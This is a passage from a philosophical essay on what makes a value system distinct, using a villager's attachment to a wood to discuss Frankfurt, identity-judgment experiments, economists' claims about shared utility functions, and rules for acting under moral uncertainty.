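However, volitional necessities cover only a small part of what anyone values. Mara might sign if the money would build a children's hospital. Keeping the wood would then not be a necessity for her, although she might still value it more than almost anything else. Most of a value system consists of trade-offs like this one, and a list of the things she could never do would leave them out. The list would also include many limits she shares with nearly everybody. For example, neither Mara nor the developer could bring themselves to burn down a school with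 the children inside, so this limit does not distinguish their values.

Frankfurt also argued that people need such limits, because someone who could care about anything would have no basis for choosing, so her choices would be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* rejects this argument and argues that people can form their own cares while remaining free to form different ones. Mara's interest in mosses seems to support the paper's view. She could have taken a pottery course instead, but her choice was not arbitrary if she had some reason to think mosses were worth loving.

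### Addictions, phobias and endorsement

An addict may be as unable to refuse a dose as Luther was to recant, and a person with a phobia may be as unable to touch a spider as the mother is to give up her child. So an inability, however strong, does not by itself show what a person cares about. Frankfurt distinguishes these cases by whether the person endorses the inability. His unwilling addict, like Lewis's, wishes he were free of the craving, so the craving overpowers his will rather than expressing it.

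A person need not have chosen her deepest commitments. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire may truly belong to someone because of its role in her life or its relation to her other desires, whether or not she adopted it freely. The mother's love for her child is plainly hers, even though she never chose it.

The endorsement test gives the right answer about the unwilling addict, but some phobias would wrongly pass it. Suppose Tomas is too frightened of bridges to cross the river to the city. He has gradually persuaded himself that village life is superior, and he is now glad that he can't leave. Frankfurt could reply that a volitional necessity has to be partly self-imposed, so Tomas's approval of the limit is not enough, and what he cares about must help to produce it. We could check this by imagining that a doctor cured his fear overnight. If he still couldn't bring himself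 to move, his attachment to the village was keeping him there, but if he left for the city at once, it was only the fear.

Frankfurt also describes a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it weakened. Perhaps the drug is one of this man's core values, which is a problem only if core values have to be admirable. The case is harder if the drug causes him to approve of his addiction, so that after a month without it he would be horrified by how he had lived. But a parent's devotion also depends partly on hormones and daily contact, just as Mara's love of the wood depends on her upbringing, and we don't usually disown a love because we know what caused it.

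The requirement can also exclude too much. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides he ought to turn in a runaway slave he has befriended, and finds he can't. He blames himself for this and would probably have liked a stronger will. Most readers think his inability shows what is best in him, but by Frankfurt's standard it is no more his own than a phobia. The mother in Frankfurt's example is in a similar position if she still believes she ought to give up her child and wishes she could.

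Scanlon's suggestion about how a desire relates to a person's other desires works better for Huck, whose inability to betray his friend fits much else that he wants and does. For a desire to be essential to someone, the rest of what he cares about would have to support it. A large role in his life would not be enough, since an addiction can determine whom an addict sees and how he spends every day.

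### Reasons to go on living

Bernard Williams distinguished desires that depend on the assumption that we will be alive from "categorical desires", which give us a reason to want to be alive at all. Mara's desire for a dentist's appointment on Friday is of the first kind, because she wants it only if she will be alive then. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Williams used the term "ground project" for a project that gives someone a reason to live and helps give her life meaning. He thought it unreasonable to demand that she give up such a project for the impersonal good, because without it she might have no reason to go on caring about anything, including the impersonal good.

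A ground project need not be selfish, and keeping an old wood could be one. But Williams thought that people usually have several connected projects, and that their lives would lose their meaning only if they lost most of these projects. If Mara stopped caring about the wood, she would still have her sister and her mosses. No single project would then be essential to her, though she would still need some of them.

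A person would not necessarily cease to exist if she lost every project that made her want to go on. Someone with severe depression may lose them all, and the loss is terrible because she is still the person suffering it.

### Which changes alter a person most?

Psychologists have tested cases similar to this one. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments. In the first, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who needs new brain tissue after a car accident. In one version, he thinks and acts as before. In the others, he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memories, all his desires or his moral conscience. Each participant read one version and rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement), with 4 as neutral.

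Participants rated whether the patient was still Jim, with higher scores meaning that he was not. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Losing his conscience made the most difference, but the average was still less than one point past neutral. The result for desires matters more here, because no longer wanting anything is about as complete a change in a value system as one can imagine, yet participants on average leaned towards saying that the patient was still Jim.

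Two of the other experiments asked about many separate traits. In one, participants imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change the person who took it. In the other, they imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much each change in him would alter his "true self". Both scales ran from 0% to 100%.

| Kind of trait | Average change after a pill (209 participants) | Average change in an old friend (79 participants) |
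|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Basic cognition, such as attention | Not included | 38.1% |
| Memory | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

In the remaining two experiments, 318 and 118 participants judged which traits would survive if a soul moved to another body or a person was reborn. Moral traits again came first. In the rebirth experiment, participants picked honesty in 89% of the trials in which it appeared, and they picked even the least popular moral trait, wholesomeness, more often than creativity or intelligence. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025 and classes it as successful.

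These categories don't correspond neatly to what people value. "Moral" traits include cowardice and politeness, while wanting to be a doctor counts as a preference. Participants thought that a pill that took away someone's wish to be a doctor would change them by 35.5%, less than one that took away their colour vision (40.6%). For someone who has wanted to practise medicine since childhood, losing that wish seems the bigger change. In the experiment about the old friend, coming to hate gardening had the smallest effect of all 56 changes, at 18.5%. Participants would presumably say that losing her love of the wood would hardly change Mara if they saw it as a taste, like a taste for gardening, but they might say it would change her profoundly if they saw it as a moral commitment.

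A later study suggests that the kind of moral belief matters too. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) found that people expected that losing a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, would change them more than losing a controversial one, such as one about abortion. But controversial beliefs are usually what distinguish one person's values from another's.

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then recruited 248 people, mostly spouses and partners of real patients, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage empathy and social behaviour, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. On one question, respondents rated how much the patient still seemed like the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The averages were 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia,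 3.37 for Alzheimer's and 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, although the three diseases interfered with daily life to a similar degree.

They also fitted a statistical model to find which symptoms accounted for these differences. Among patients who were otherwise alike, an increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. Loss of language had a smaller effect, at 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect. This is better evidence than stories about transplants, because the respondents knew the patients well. But each respondent rated both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife whose husband had become cruel to her might have rated him more harshly on both.

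### Features that cause many others

Moral traits might seem so important because people think they cause much else about a person. Stephanie Chen, Oleg Urminsky and Daniel Bartels tested a general version of this idea in *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity* (2016). They call a feature causally central if it has many causal links to a person's other features. They ran three experiments, some measuring people's beliefs about these links and others manipulating those beliefs. Participants thought a change in a causally central feature was more disruptive to identity, whether they were judging themselves or others.

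Chen and colleagues' claim is about what people *believe* causes what, so it may be consistent with Strohminger and Nichols's results, which may seem to count against it. Participants thought that a worse attention span would alter an old friend less than any of the moral changes would, even though attention affects nearly everything a person does. But people may believe that kindness shapes a life more than attention does.

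Causal centrality partly fits Mara's case. Her love of the wood led her to join the committee, study mosses and stay in the village, while her dislike of gold lettering on gravestones has led to nothing. But insomnia could also make her short-tempered, make her lose a job and lead her to walk in the woods at night, and it still would not be one of her values. And if an illness kept her indoors for the rest of her life, her love of the wood would have far fewer effects, though she might love it as much as ever. Gorman's question, which of her features explain the others, is more useful if we ask for her reasons as well as for causes. Her love of the wood gives her a reason to attend committee meetings, while her insomnia affects her attendance only as a cause, by making her late.

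### Whose values decide what someone is really like?

Many of these experiments use the idea of a true self, the person someone is deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) gave 130 participants short descriptions of people who had changed for the better or for the worse, and asked whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" acquired from society. Participants gave the true self more credit for the improvements. In a second study, with 201 participants, liberals and conservatives disagreed about which political changes came from the true self.

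Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of every four changes for the better to the true self, and 2.14 of every four changes for the worse, which is still slightly more than half. The table shows how strongly participants in the second study agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, that a change came from the true self.

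| Participants | Liberal changes, such as a climate-change denier coming to support the environment | Conservative changes, such as an atheist becoming religious |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Everyone read the same descriptions, so the difference between the two groups must come from the participants, not the people in the stories. The effect accounted for 35% of the relevant variation in the answers in the replication, compared with about 4% in the original study.

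Judgments about what a person *values* follow a similar pattern. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) discuss evidence that people are more likely to say that someone values a thing when they themselves think it is good, and argue that people's beliefs about the true self explain this. The judge's character may matter as well as her politics. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give moral traits less extra weight, or none, when they judge identity.

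Judgments about whether someone is still herself after losing a value are weak evidence about which values are core. If Mara lost interest in the wood, her friends at the fund might say that she was no longer herself, while the developer might say that she had come to her senses. Their answers would reflect how each of them feels about woods. What Mara had given up for the wood would be better evidence of how important it had been to her.

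### A different person or someone else?

People who say "She's a different person since the divorce" normally mean that she has changed a lot, not that she is literally someone else. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that many experiments on identity fail to distinguish being similar to someone from being the same individual. They imagine Bob, who is kind and generous at 20 and later becomes a selfish man who robs shops and kicks dogs. He is very unlike his younger self, but he is still the same individual, with the same birthday.

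In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) reply by reversing the story. If Bob starts out terrible and becomes kind, he changes just as much as in the original story, yet people usually say that he is still the same person. They argue that people believe everyone has a good essence, which the improved Bob has found and the corrupted Bob has lost. They add that participants' belief in a good essence explains their judgments of identity, whereas their ratings of similarity don't. They regard the passport as a matter of legal identity, which can stay the same after the original person is gone.

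In *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, the answer printed with that reply, Starmans and Bloom accept that people see improvement as less of a transformation than decline. But they think this concerns which of Bob's features are most important, and that he could lose the most important one and still exist. They also point out that legal identity partly depends on our beliefs about who is who. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body, we would treat the patient as Fred and change the paperwork, but we don't do this for people who become wicked.

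In the pill experiment, the top of the scale read "They're completely different now", which anyone might say of a brother who had joined a cult without meaning he was literally a different person. The statement that the patient is "still Jim" is harder to read in this way, but average answers to it stayed close to neutral. Strohminger and Nichols have since worked with Vilius Dranseika on a linguistic task meant to separate the two senses of sameness. On the present evidence, Starmans and Bloom seem to be right about survival. De Freitas and colleagues have also shown that people don't just count differences when they decide how much someone has changed.

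These experiments measure people's opinions, which may not settle what a person is. Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, argues that the way we think about the self partly determines what the self is. If so, the experiments could be evidence about persons as well as beliefs, but they still wouldn't show which features are essential to a particular value system. Suppose people are right that nobody could survive the loss of her moral goodness. Mara and Ines are both good, but one of them would do almost anything for Alder Wood, while the other would accept houses there if the village meeting voted for them. Goodness could be essential to both women without being what makes their values different.

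### If Mara stopped caring about the wood

Suppose that at sixty Mara recovers from a stroke and no longer cares about Alder Wood. She is as kind as ever and remembers the committee meetings, but she can't see why she went to them. Her sister may say that Mara isn't herself, but she will still visit her in hospital and treat her as the same person.

If keeping the wood had been a volitional necessity for Mara, Frankfurt would say that the boundaries of her will had moved and that she had lost part of what made her the individual she was. This describes well how much she has lost. But if it means that the earlier Mara no longer exists, nobody is left to have suffered the loss. Her value system, however, has clearly changed, and it may now be a different one, because so many of her choices depended on the wood.

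Conversely, the newcomer to the village shared Mara's old values but was never Mara. If Mara had pledged 3,000 to the fund before her stroke, the treasurer could fairly ask her for the money, even though she no longer cares what happens to the wood, but he could not fairly ask the newcomer for it.

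## Could all differences in values be differences in circumstances?

The newcomer to the village shares Mara's values without sharing her history. Some economists have gone much further and claimed that everybody shares one value system. On this view, people seem to want different things only because they face different prices, have different skills or have lived through different events. Mara and the developer would then have the same values, and everything that divides them would be incidental.

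### Music, heroin and mosses

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose that tastes hardly differ between people or over time. They think economists who explain behaviour by a difference in tastes have given up too early, and should keep looking for differences in prices and incomes, some of which are hard to see.

In Stigler and Becker's model, people ultimately want things they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill, rather than the goods they buy. The price of such a thing is what a particular person has to give up to produce it. For example, the economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker say instead that listening builds skill, which lowers the price of appreciating music.

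Suppose a beginner listens for an hour a week and gets one unit of appreciation from it. With practice, she gets four units an hour, so each unit takes her only 15 minutes. If that leads her to want 16 times as much appreciation as before, she will listen for four hours a week. If she wants only twice as much, she will listen for half an hour. In the model, her tastes are the same as before in both cases.

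Heroin works in reverse, because past use reduces the euphoria each dose gives. Suppose one dose a day used to give a user four units of euphoria, and a dose now gives only one. If he settles for two units, he needs two doses a day. His use has doubled while his euphoria has halved, again without any change in his tastes. The model also makes testable predictions, such as that a tax will reduce consumption less for harmful addictions like heroin than for beneficial ones like music.

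But Stigler and Becker mention that the same analysis can be stated by saying that an extra hour of music is now worth more to the listener. Her ranking has changed if we take her to value listening, but not if we take her to value appreciation. They defend the description in terms of appreciation by how much economists can explain with it, but don't claim to prove that it is the true one. They also say they would welcome an account of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

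The model fits Mara's mosses quite well. She found them dull before she learned to tell them apart, and perhaps all she gained was an easier way to enjoy herself outdoors. It fits Alder Wood less well. Suppose a teacher could, in an afternoon, get her to know Birch Wood as well as she knows Alder Wood. If she wanted only the enjoyment that her knowledge makes possible, she could then accept losing Alder Wood without regret. If she still wanted it preserved, including after her death, then she cares about something she doesn't produce for herself with time and skill.

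### One utility function for everyone

The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, also thinks that people have much the same basic desires, such as those for health, friendship, knowledge and worthwhile accomplishments. He discusses a man who dislikes caviar but would love it after training his palate. He says the man's two preferences don't conflict if we describe the options fully. The man wants caviar with a trained palate and doesn't want it with an untrained one.

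Harsanyi accepts that people's preferences differ even when their basic desires don't. For example, one person may put work before family and another may do the opposite. If both are fully informed, the difference must come from their inborn drives, their experiences and the social influences on them.

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) reconstructs a more ambitious argument that Harsanyi had based on this idea in 1977. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. Harsanyi held that something in their genes or their past must explain the difference. He argued that the two people will rank the lives the same way if each life is described with those causes included. He wanted this result because a ranking that everyone shared would let us say whether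 one person was better off than another.

There is a simple way to make it look as if everyone shares a utility function. Let u_i(x) be the utility of outcome x to person i, and let c_i stand for that person's circumstances. Then define a single function U by

U(x, c_i) = u_i(x).

Suppose Mara grew up beside the wood and the developer grew up in an overcrowded flat. The function for the two of them is:

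| Outcome | Circumstances: grew up beside the wood | Circumstances: grew up in an overcrowded flat |
|---|---|---|
| The wood stands | 1 | 0 |
| Houses replace it | 0 | 1 |

This method works for any group of people, as long as those with different utility functions also have different circumstances. If two of them have the same circumstances, we can count more facts as circumstances until theirs differ. We could even use telephone numbers, which have nothing to do with what anyone wants. The method would also give Mara the same utility function as a man who wanted every wood on Earth burned. Since it can't fail, its success isn't evidence that people share any values.

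Suppose a psychologist discovered a single law that explained how everyone's childhood produces their preferences. This would be an interesting discovery, but people with different childhoods could still want opposite things under the same law.

### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains that Harsanyi's argument goes wrong because the function U contains a separate preference ordering for each set of circumstances and no ordering that covers them all. Each column of the table lists one person's preferences, and comparing numbers across columns doesn't show what anyone prefers. Broome therefore writes such functions with a semicolon, as U(x; c), to separate the things a person ranks (x) from the things that cause her to rank them as she does (c).

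Broome finds the same mistake in a 1978 model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simplified version, a drinker's utility today is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ is the whisky she drank yesterday, and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she consumes today. The more she drank yesterday, the more bread she will give up for whisky today. Suppose she has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread today. If she drank 3 units of whisky yesterday instead of 1, her utility today is 12 instead of 8, so the extra whisky seems to have done her good.

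However, we can divide the whole function by w₁ to get w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences between whisky and bread today. In this version, the extra whisky yesterday lowers her utility from 8 to 4. So although yesterday's whisky affects what she wants today, we can't tell from either version whether she is glad that she drank it.

People can have preferences about the causes of their preferences. Mara, for example, may be glad that she grew up in the country. She can have preferences about any childhood she imagines, but the one she actually had shaped those preferences, and she imagines every childhood as someone who grew up beside Alder Wood. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested that a cause no longer shapes a preference once it becomes part of what the preference is about. Broome calls this a fantasy, because people can't escape their values by contemplating lives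 in which they would have different ones.

Two people can therefore disagree about enlarged outcomes as well. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values adding to knowledge. He knows he would value it less as an adviser, but he values it now. He expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Adding more about how each of them came to hold these values won't resolve the disagreement, since each will judge the longer description by the values they already have.

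Broome finds a second argument in Harsanyi's book that doesn't make this mistake. If I took on all your characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for me as it is for you. The same is true for anyone else. If rational and informed people prefer whatever would be better for them, they should therefore all rank such lives alike. Broome accepts everything except the last step. He doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better. If there isn't, rational and informed people can weigh the goods in those lives differently.

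In his later paper, Harsanyi is more cautious. He asks people to set aside their own attitudes as far as they can when they compare lives, as a historian with strong political views tries to be fair to the past. He expects them to reach similar conclusions most of the time. That seems a reasonable way to compare people's welfare, but even perfect agreement about enlarged lives would not give people the same values. Mara and the developer might agree that a life of loving a wood that survives is exactly as good as a life of wanting houses that get built, but they would still vote against each other at the village meeting.

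### Is Mara's childhood part of what she wants?

We can test whether Mara's childhood beside Alder Wood (fact D) is part of what she wants or only a cause of it by changing what she believes about it. Suppose old letters show that her family lived beside Birch Wood until she was ten, and that she has been attaching her memories to the wrong wood. If she transfers her gift to Birch Wood, she wanted to protect the wood of her childhood, whichever it was. If she goes on supporting Alder Wood, her childhood was at most a cause. If she loses interest in both woods, her belief about her childhood may have been a condition for loving Alder Wood without being what she loved about it.

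If D is part of what she wants, the claim that people differ only in their circumstances is quite plausible for this one value. Another woman, Petra, grew up beside Birch Wood and wants the wood of her own childhood kept. She and Mara support different woods, but each could describe her aim as keeping "the wood I grew up beside". Similarly, two parents who each want their own child to get the last place on a school trip are competing, but we wouldn't normally say that they have different values. Greaves and Lederman call these preferences self-locating, because they depend on who the person is and not only on what the world is like.

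If D is only a cause, Mara wants Alder Wood kept and Petra wants Birch Wood kept, and childhood is not part of what either of them wants. Their upbringings then explain how they came to want different things, without showing that they want the same thing. When economists say that circumstances explain a difference, they may mean the situation someone acts in, including her income and the prices she faces, or they may mean whatever made her the person she is. Explanations of the first kind can show that two people share a value. If all preferences have causes, every value anyone has can be explained in the second way.

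### Values that began by accident

Suppose Mara's parents chose the house beside Alder Wood by tossing a coin. She could easily have been Petra, and she might find that unsettling. But her love of this wood could still be essential to her values, even though she has it only by luck.

G. A. Cohen, whose argument about fact-insensitive principles was discussed earlier, worried about his own convictions in this way. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he observes that philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between kinds of truth if they had studied at Oxford and mostly rejected it if they had studied at Harvard. Cohen had gone to Oxford, and it disturbed him that this might be why he accepted the distinction. He also imagines twins separated at birth who grow up to be a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. When they meet, each has to admit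 that she would probably have held her sister's beliefs if she had grown up in her sister's home.

Cohen questions whether we have good reason to hold such convictions. If the twin's only ground for preferring her own church is one that her sister could match, it is hard to see why she should trust it. The philosopher Roger White has defended the reply that learning about a belief's origin doesn't undermine it unless it also tells us something about how reliable we are or how good our evidence is. Someone who learned arithmetic because she happened to live near a school has no reason to doubt her sums. The twin's case is worse because her equally intelligent sister disagrees with her, but her reason for doubt may then come mostly from that disagreement rather than from the origin of her belief.

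Mara is in a better position than the twin. She doesn't have to believe that Alder Wood is objectively finer than Birch Wood, or that Petra is making a mistake. Most people who met their spouse because a train was late don't love them less for knowing that.

Sharon Street raises the problem on a larger scale in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), which argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what human beings tend to value. If we had evolved more like lions, for example, males might have felt strongly that they ought to kill other males' young. Street thinks this is a serious problem for anyone who believes there are truths about value that don't depend on what anyone values. On that view, either evolution pushed us towards those truths by coincidence, or it favoured ancestors who could detect them, which she considers a poor scientific explanation. David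 Enoch has replied that if survival is generally good, creatures that evolved to value their survival would end up with roughly correct values without having to detect anything. Street objects that such replies take for granted a value judgment of the kind that is in doubt.

Street herself thinks that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person already values. On this view, a contingent starting point isn't a defect, because everybody has one and nobody could judge anything without one. We can still criticise a particular value, but only from the standpoint of our other values. So Mara should worry about the coin toss only if something else she cares about gives her a reason to.

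Some origins do give people such a reason. Harsanyi describes someone who takes a liking to a new acquaintance because the acquaintance's accent or appearance resembles that of a good teacher from long ago. He had good reason to be grateful to the teacher, but he now feels that gratitude towards someone who did nothing to earn it. If he realised this, he would probably want to judge the acquaintance afresh. Mara's case is different because she spent her childhood in the very wood she loves. Her love would look more like the mistaken liking if she had been happy in another wood and loved Alder Wood only because it smelled the same.

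Whether a value is justified is a separate question from whether it is essential. If the coin had landed the other way, Mara would have loved Birch Wood, so she could easily have had a different value system. But her love of Alder Wood can still be essential to the one she has, just as a lemon cake is still a lemon cake if the cook added lemon only because the vanilla had run out. The history does matter if learning about it would make her give up the value, but even then she would be losing part of her value system.

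### When a dispute about values is about facts

People often say that those who seem to disagree about values really disagree about facts. The blog post *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?* defends this claim with two polls of American Republicans, taken before the United States struck Iran. In a YouGov poll, only 23% supported a strike. In a CNN poll, only 27% opposed one, but its question was conditional. The post concludes that for most Republicans the dispute was about whether Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon.

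This evidence is suggestive but weak. The polls came from different companies, and a person can be undecided without supporting or opposing a strike. The condition might also have made people think about a threat they would otherwise have given little weight, as the first question did in the 1950 survey about journalists. A single poll that asked each question of a random half of its sample would be more informative. Even then, a large effect would show only that many people's support depends on a fact, not that everyone would agree about a strike if they agreed about that fact.

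We can find out whether a particular dispute is factual by asking both sides what they would support under various assumptions. Suppose Mara and the developer think the main questions are whether local families would otherwise lack homes and whether there is another site for the houses.

| Would families lack homes? | Is there another site? | Mara would | The developer would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep the wood | Keep the wood |
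| Yes | No | Build | Build |
| No | Yes | Keep the wood | Keep the wood |
| No | No | Keep the wood | Build |

If Mara and the developer agree that families need homes, but quarrel because Mara believes there is another site and the developer believes there isn't, their dispute is factual and a surveyor could settle it. But they would still disagree if it turned out that nobody lacked a home and there was no other site, as in the last row.

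That wouldn't quite prove that their values differ. The developer may be assuming that new houses would keep the village school open, while Mara assumes that the school is safe. We could add a column for the school and ask again. As with Sen's test, we can't be sure we have thought of every relevant assumption, so the case for a difference in values gets stronger only as we rule out plausible factual explanations. We should also check for differences in their situations. If the developer would keep the wood once someone paid off his bank loan, his wish to build may reflect his debts more than how much he cares about woods.

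What people do when the facts come in is more reliable evidence than what they say about imaginary cases. If a trusted survey finds another site and the developer moves his plans there, the factual explanation was probably right. If he immediately finds a new reason to build on the wood each time somebody answers the last one, he is more likely to have wanted to build there anyway, though he may just be stubborn. The blog post attributes much of people's failure to update to bias, but also raises the question of whether whatever stops them from updating is itself a value.

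This may be partly right. Suppose Mara won't open the report on homelessness because she is afraid it would make her support the houses. Her fear suggests that she and the developer agree about what homeless families are owed, at least if the report is right. But she also wants to keep being someone who defends Alder Wood, and she can't learn from the report how much that should count.

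## Does the answer depend on what the distinction is for?

Mara and the developer can argue about Alder Wood without asking how many value systems there are in the village. But someone who is unsure which moral theory is right may have to decide whether two similar views count as one theory or two, and someone who wants a fair compromise between value systems has to decide which ones to include. If the right way to distinguish value systems depends on the purpose, there may be no single answer to which features are essential.

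### Following the theory you find most probable

Suppose Mara's fund once promised a farmer that it would never sell Alder Wood. The farmer is dead, and a buyer now offers enough money to build a clinic that would save several lives. Mara is unsure what morality requires. Her credence (degree of belief) is 0.4 in a duty-based theory, under which she must keep the promise. Her credence is 0.6 in consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, and under that theory she should sell.

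My Favourite Theory is the rule that you should do whatever the theory you find most probable permits. By this rule, Mara should sell. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and acting accordingly.

A friend then reminds her that consequentialists disagree about which results are good. Mara is equally drawn to three versions, which measure results by happiness, by whether people get what they want, and by a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, so each gets 0.2. All three imply that she should sell, so she is still 60% confident that selling is right. But the duty-based theory, at 0.4, is now the most probable one, so under the rule she should keep the wood. If she then divided the duty-based theory into two equally probable versions, all five theories would tie.

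In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) conclude that without a way to tell theories apart, the rule "simply fails to function". Philosophers have no agreed list of theories, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), they disagree even about what a moral theory is.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed treating two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. Like the equivalence of utility functions, this criterion ignores any difference that can't affect what you do.

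The criterion has the advantage of making sameness transitive, which agreement on 90 choices out of 100 was not. If Mara is certain that one theory will never diverge from a second, and that the second will never diverge from a third, she must also be certain that the first will never diverge from the third. But the criterion can also give odd results. Two theories that differ only about how to treat the crew of a spaceship are one theory for Mara and two for an astronaut. And two theories that agree about every act count as one even if they disagree completely about why we should act that way.

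MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord raise a more serious objection in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, shared unequally, and a slightly smaller one, shared equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total, and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 versions of prioritarianism. All of them favour equal shares in this case, but they disagree in a few rare cases. Under the criterion, those disagreements make them 98 different theories with 1% credence each, so utilitarianism is her favourite. Under the rule, she should therefore choose the unequal distribution, although she is 98% sure that this is wrong.

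Asking for 99% certainty instead of complete certainty would bring back the problem with agreement on 90 choices. Each version might have only a 1% chance of ever diverging from the next, but over 97 steps the chance that the first and the last diverge could reach 97%.

Gustafsson replies that the objection must assume one of two things. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a rival rule with its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a correct way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that any disadvantage the criterion gives to theories with an arbitrary element, such as an exact degree of priority for the badly off, may be fair, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory. The appeal to a correct grouping is of limited help, because nobody has specified that grouping.

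Gustafsson has since rejected the rule for a different reason. Suppose you are evenly divided between two theories and are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a gamble on that theory and a safe option. The gamble is worth 5 by the theory the paper supports and 1 by the other, while the safe option is worth 4 by both. The rule requires you to gamble whichever theory the paper supports. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so always gambling has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always playing safe is worth 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is true, so you would do better by both theories if you broke the rule.

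### Rules that don't need a count

The rival that Gustafsson mentions is My Favourite Option, which is to choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. Mara is 60% confident that selling is right, however many theories she divides that 60% between, so she should sell. But the rule can lead her in circles. Suppose three equally probable theories rank the fund's possible projects as follows:

| Theory | Best | Middle | Worst |
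|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wood | Meadow | Library |
| Second | Meadow | Library | Wood |
| Third | Library | Wood | Meadow |

Two of the three theories rank the library above the wood, two rank the meadow above the library, and two rank the wood above the meadow. If Mara starts with the wood and pays a pound each time to move to the option that is more likely to be right, she will go from the wood to the library, then to the meadow, and then back to the wood. She will be three pounds poorer, and all three theories imply that she should have stayed where she was.

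My Favourite Option also ignores how much is at stake. A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, accounts for this by averaging how strongly each theory favours an option, weighted by the theory's probability. Suppose selling the wood is 10 units worse than keeping it according to the duty-based theory, because it breaks the promise, but 2 units better according to every version of consequentialism. The case for keeping the wood is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The case for selling is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, or 3 × (0.2 × 2) = 1.2 if she counts three versions. By this rule, she should keep the wood either way.

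However, we made up the 10 and the 2, and moral theories don't specify how to convert one theory's units into another's. In a village of 1,000 people, one extra unit of well-being for one person raises the total by 1 and the average by 0.001. If we treated a unit of total well-being as equal to a unit of average well-being, a theory about averages would hardly ever affect a decision, and Gustafsson thinks any other conversion rate would be arbitrary. The rule can also give too much influence to a theory that almost nobody believes. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory that says killing an insect is as bad as killing a person.

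Newberry and Ord prefer to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Together, three consequentialist parties of 20 delegates have as many votes as one party of 60. But if each party bargained as a bloc, it might matter again whether the parliament had two parties or four.

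The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of theory. In another of their examples, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, in which case she should have the pork pie, because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that the welfare of pigs counts too but that of clams doesn't, which favours linguine with clams, and 10% that all animals count, which favours lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a ban on pork, which permits the linguine and the curry. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the pie. Under My Favourite Option, she should choose the linguine, which is 50% likely to be permissible. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she should plausibly choose the curry, because far more is at stake for the animals than for her.

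The boundary between two moral theories therefore matters to someone deciding what to do mainly if she uses a rule that counts theories. That seems a good reason to avoid such rules, since Mara's choice between a promise and a clinic should not depend on whether she counts three views as one theory.

### A compromise with distant strangers

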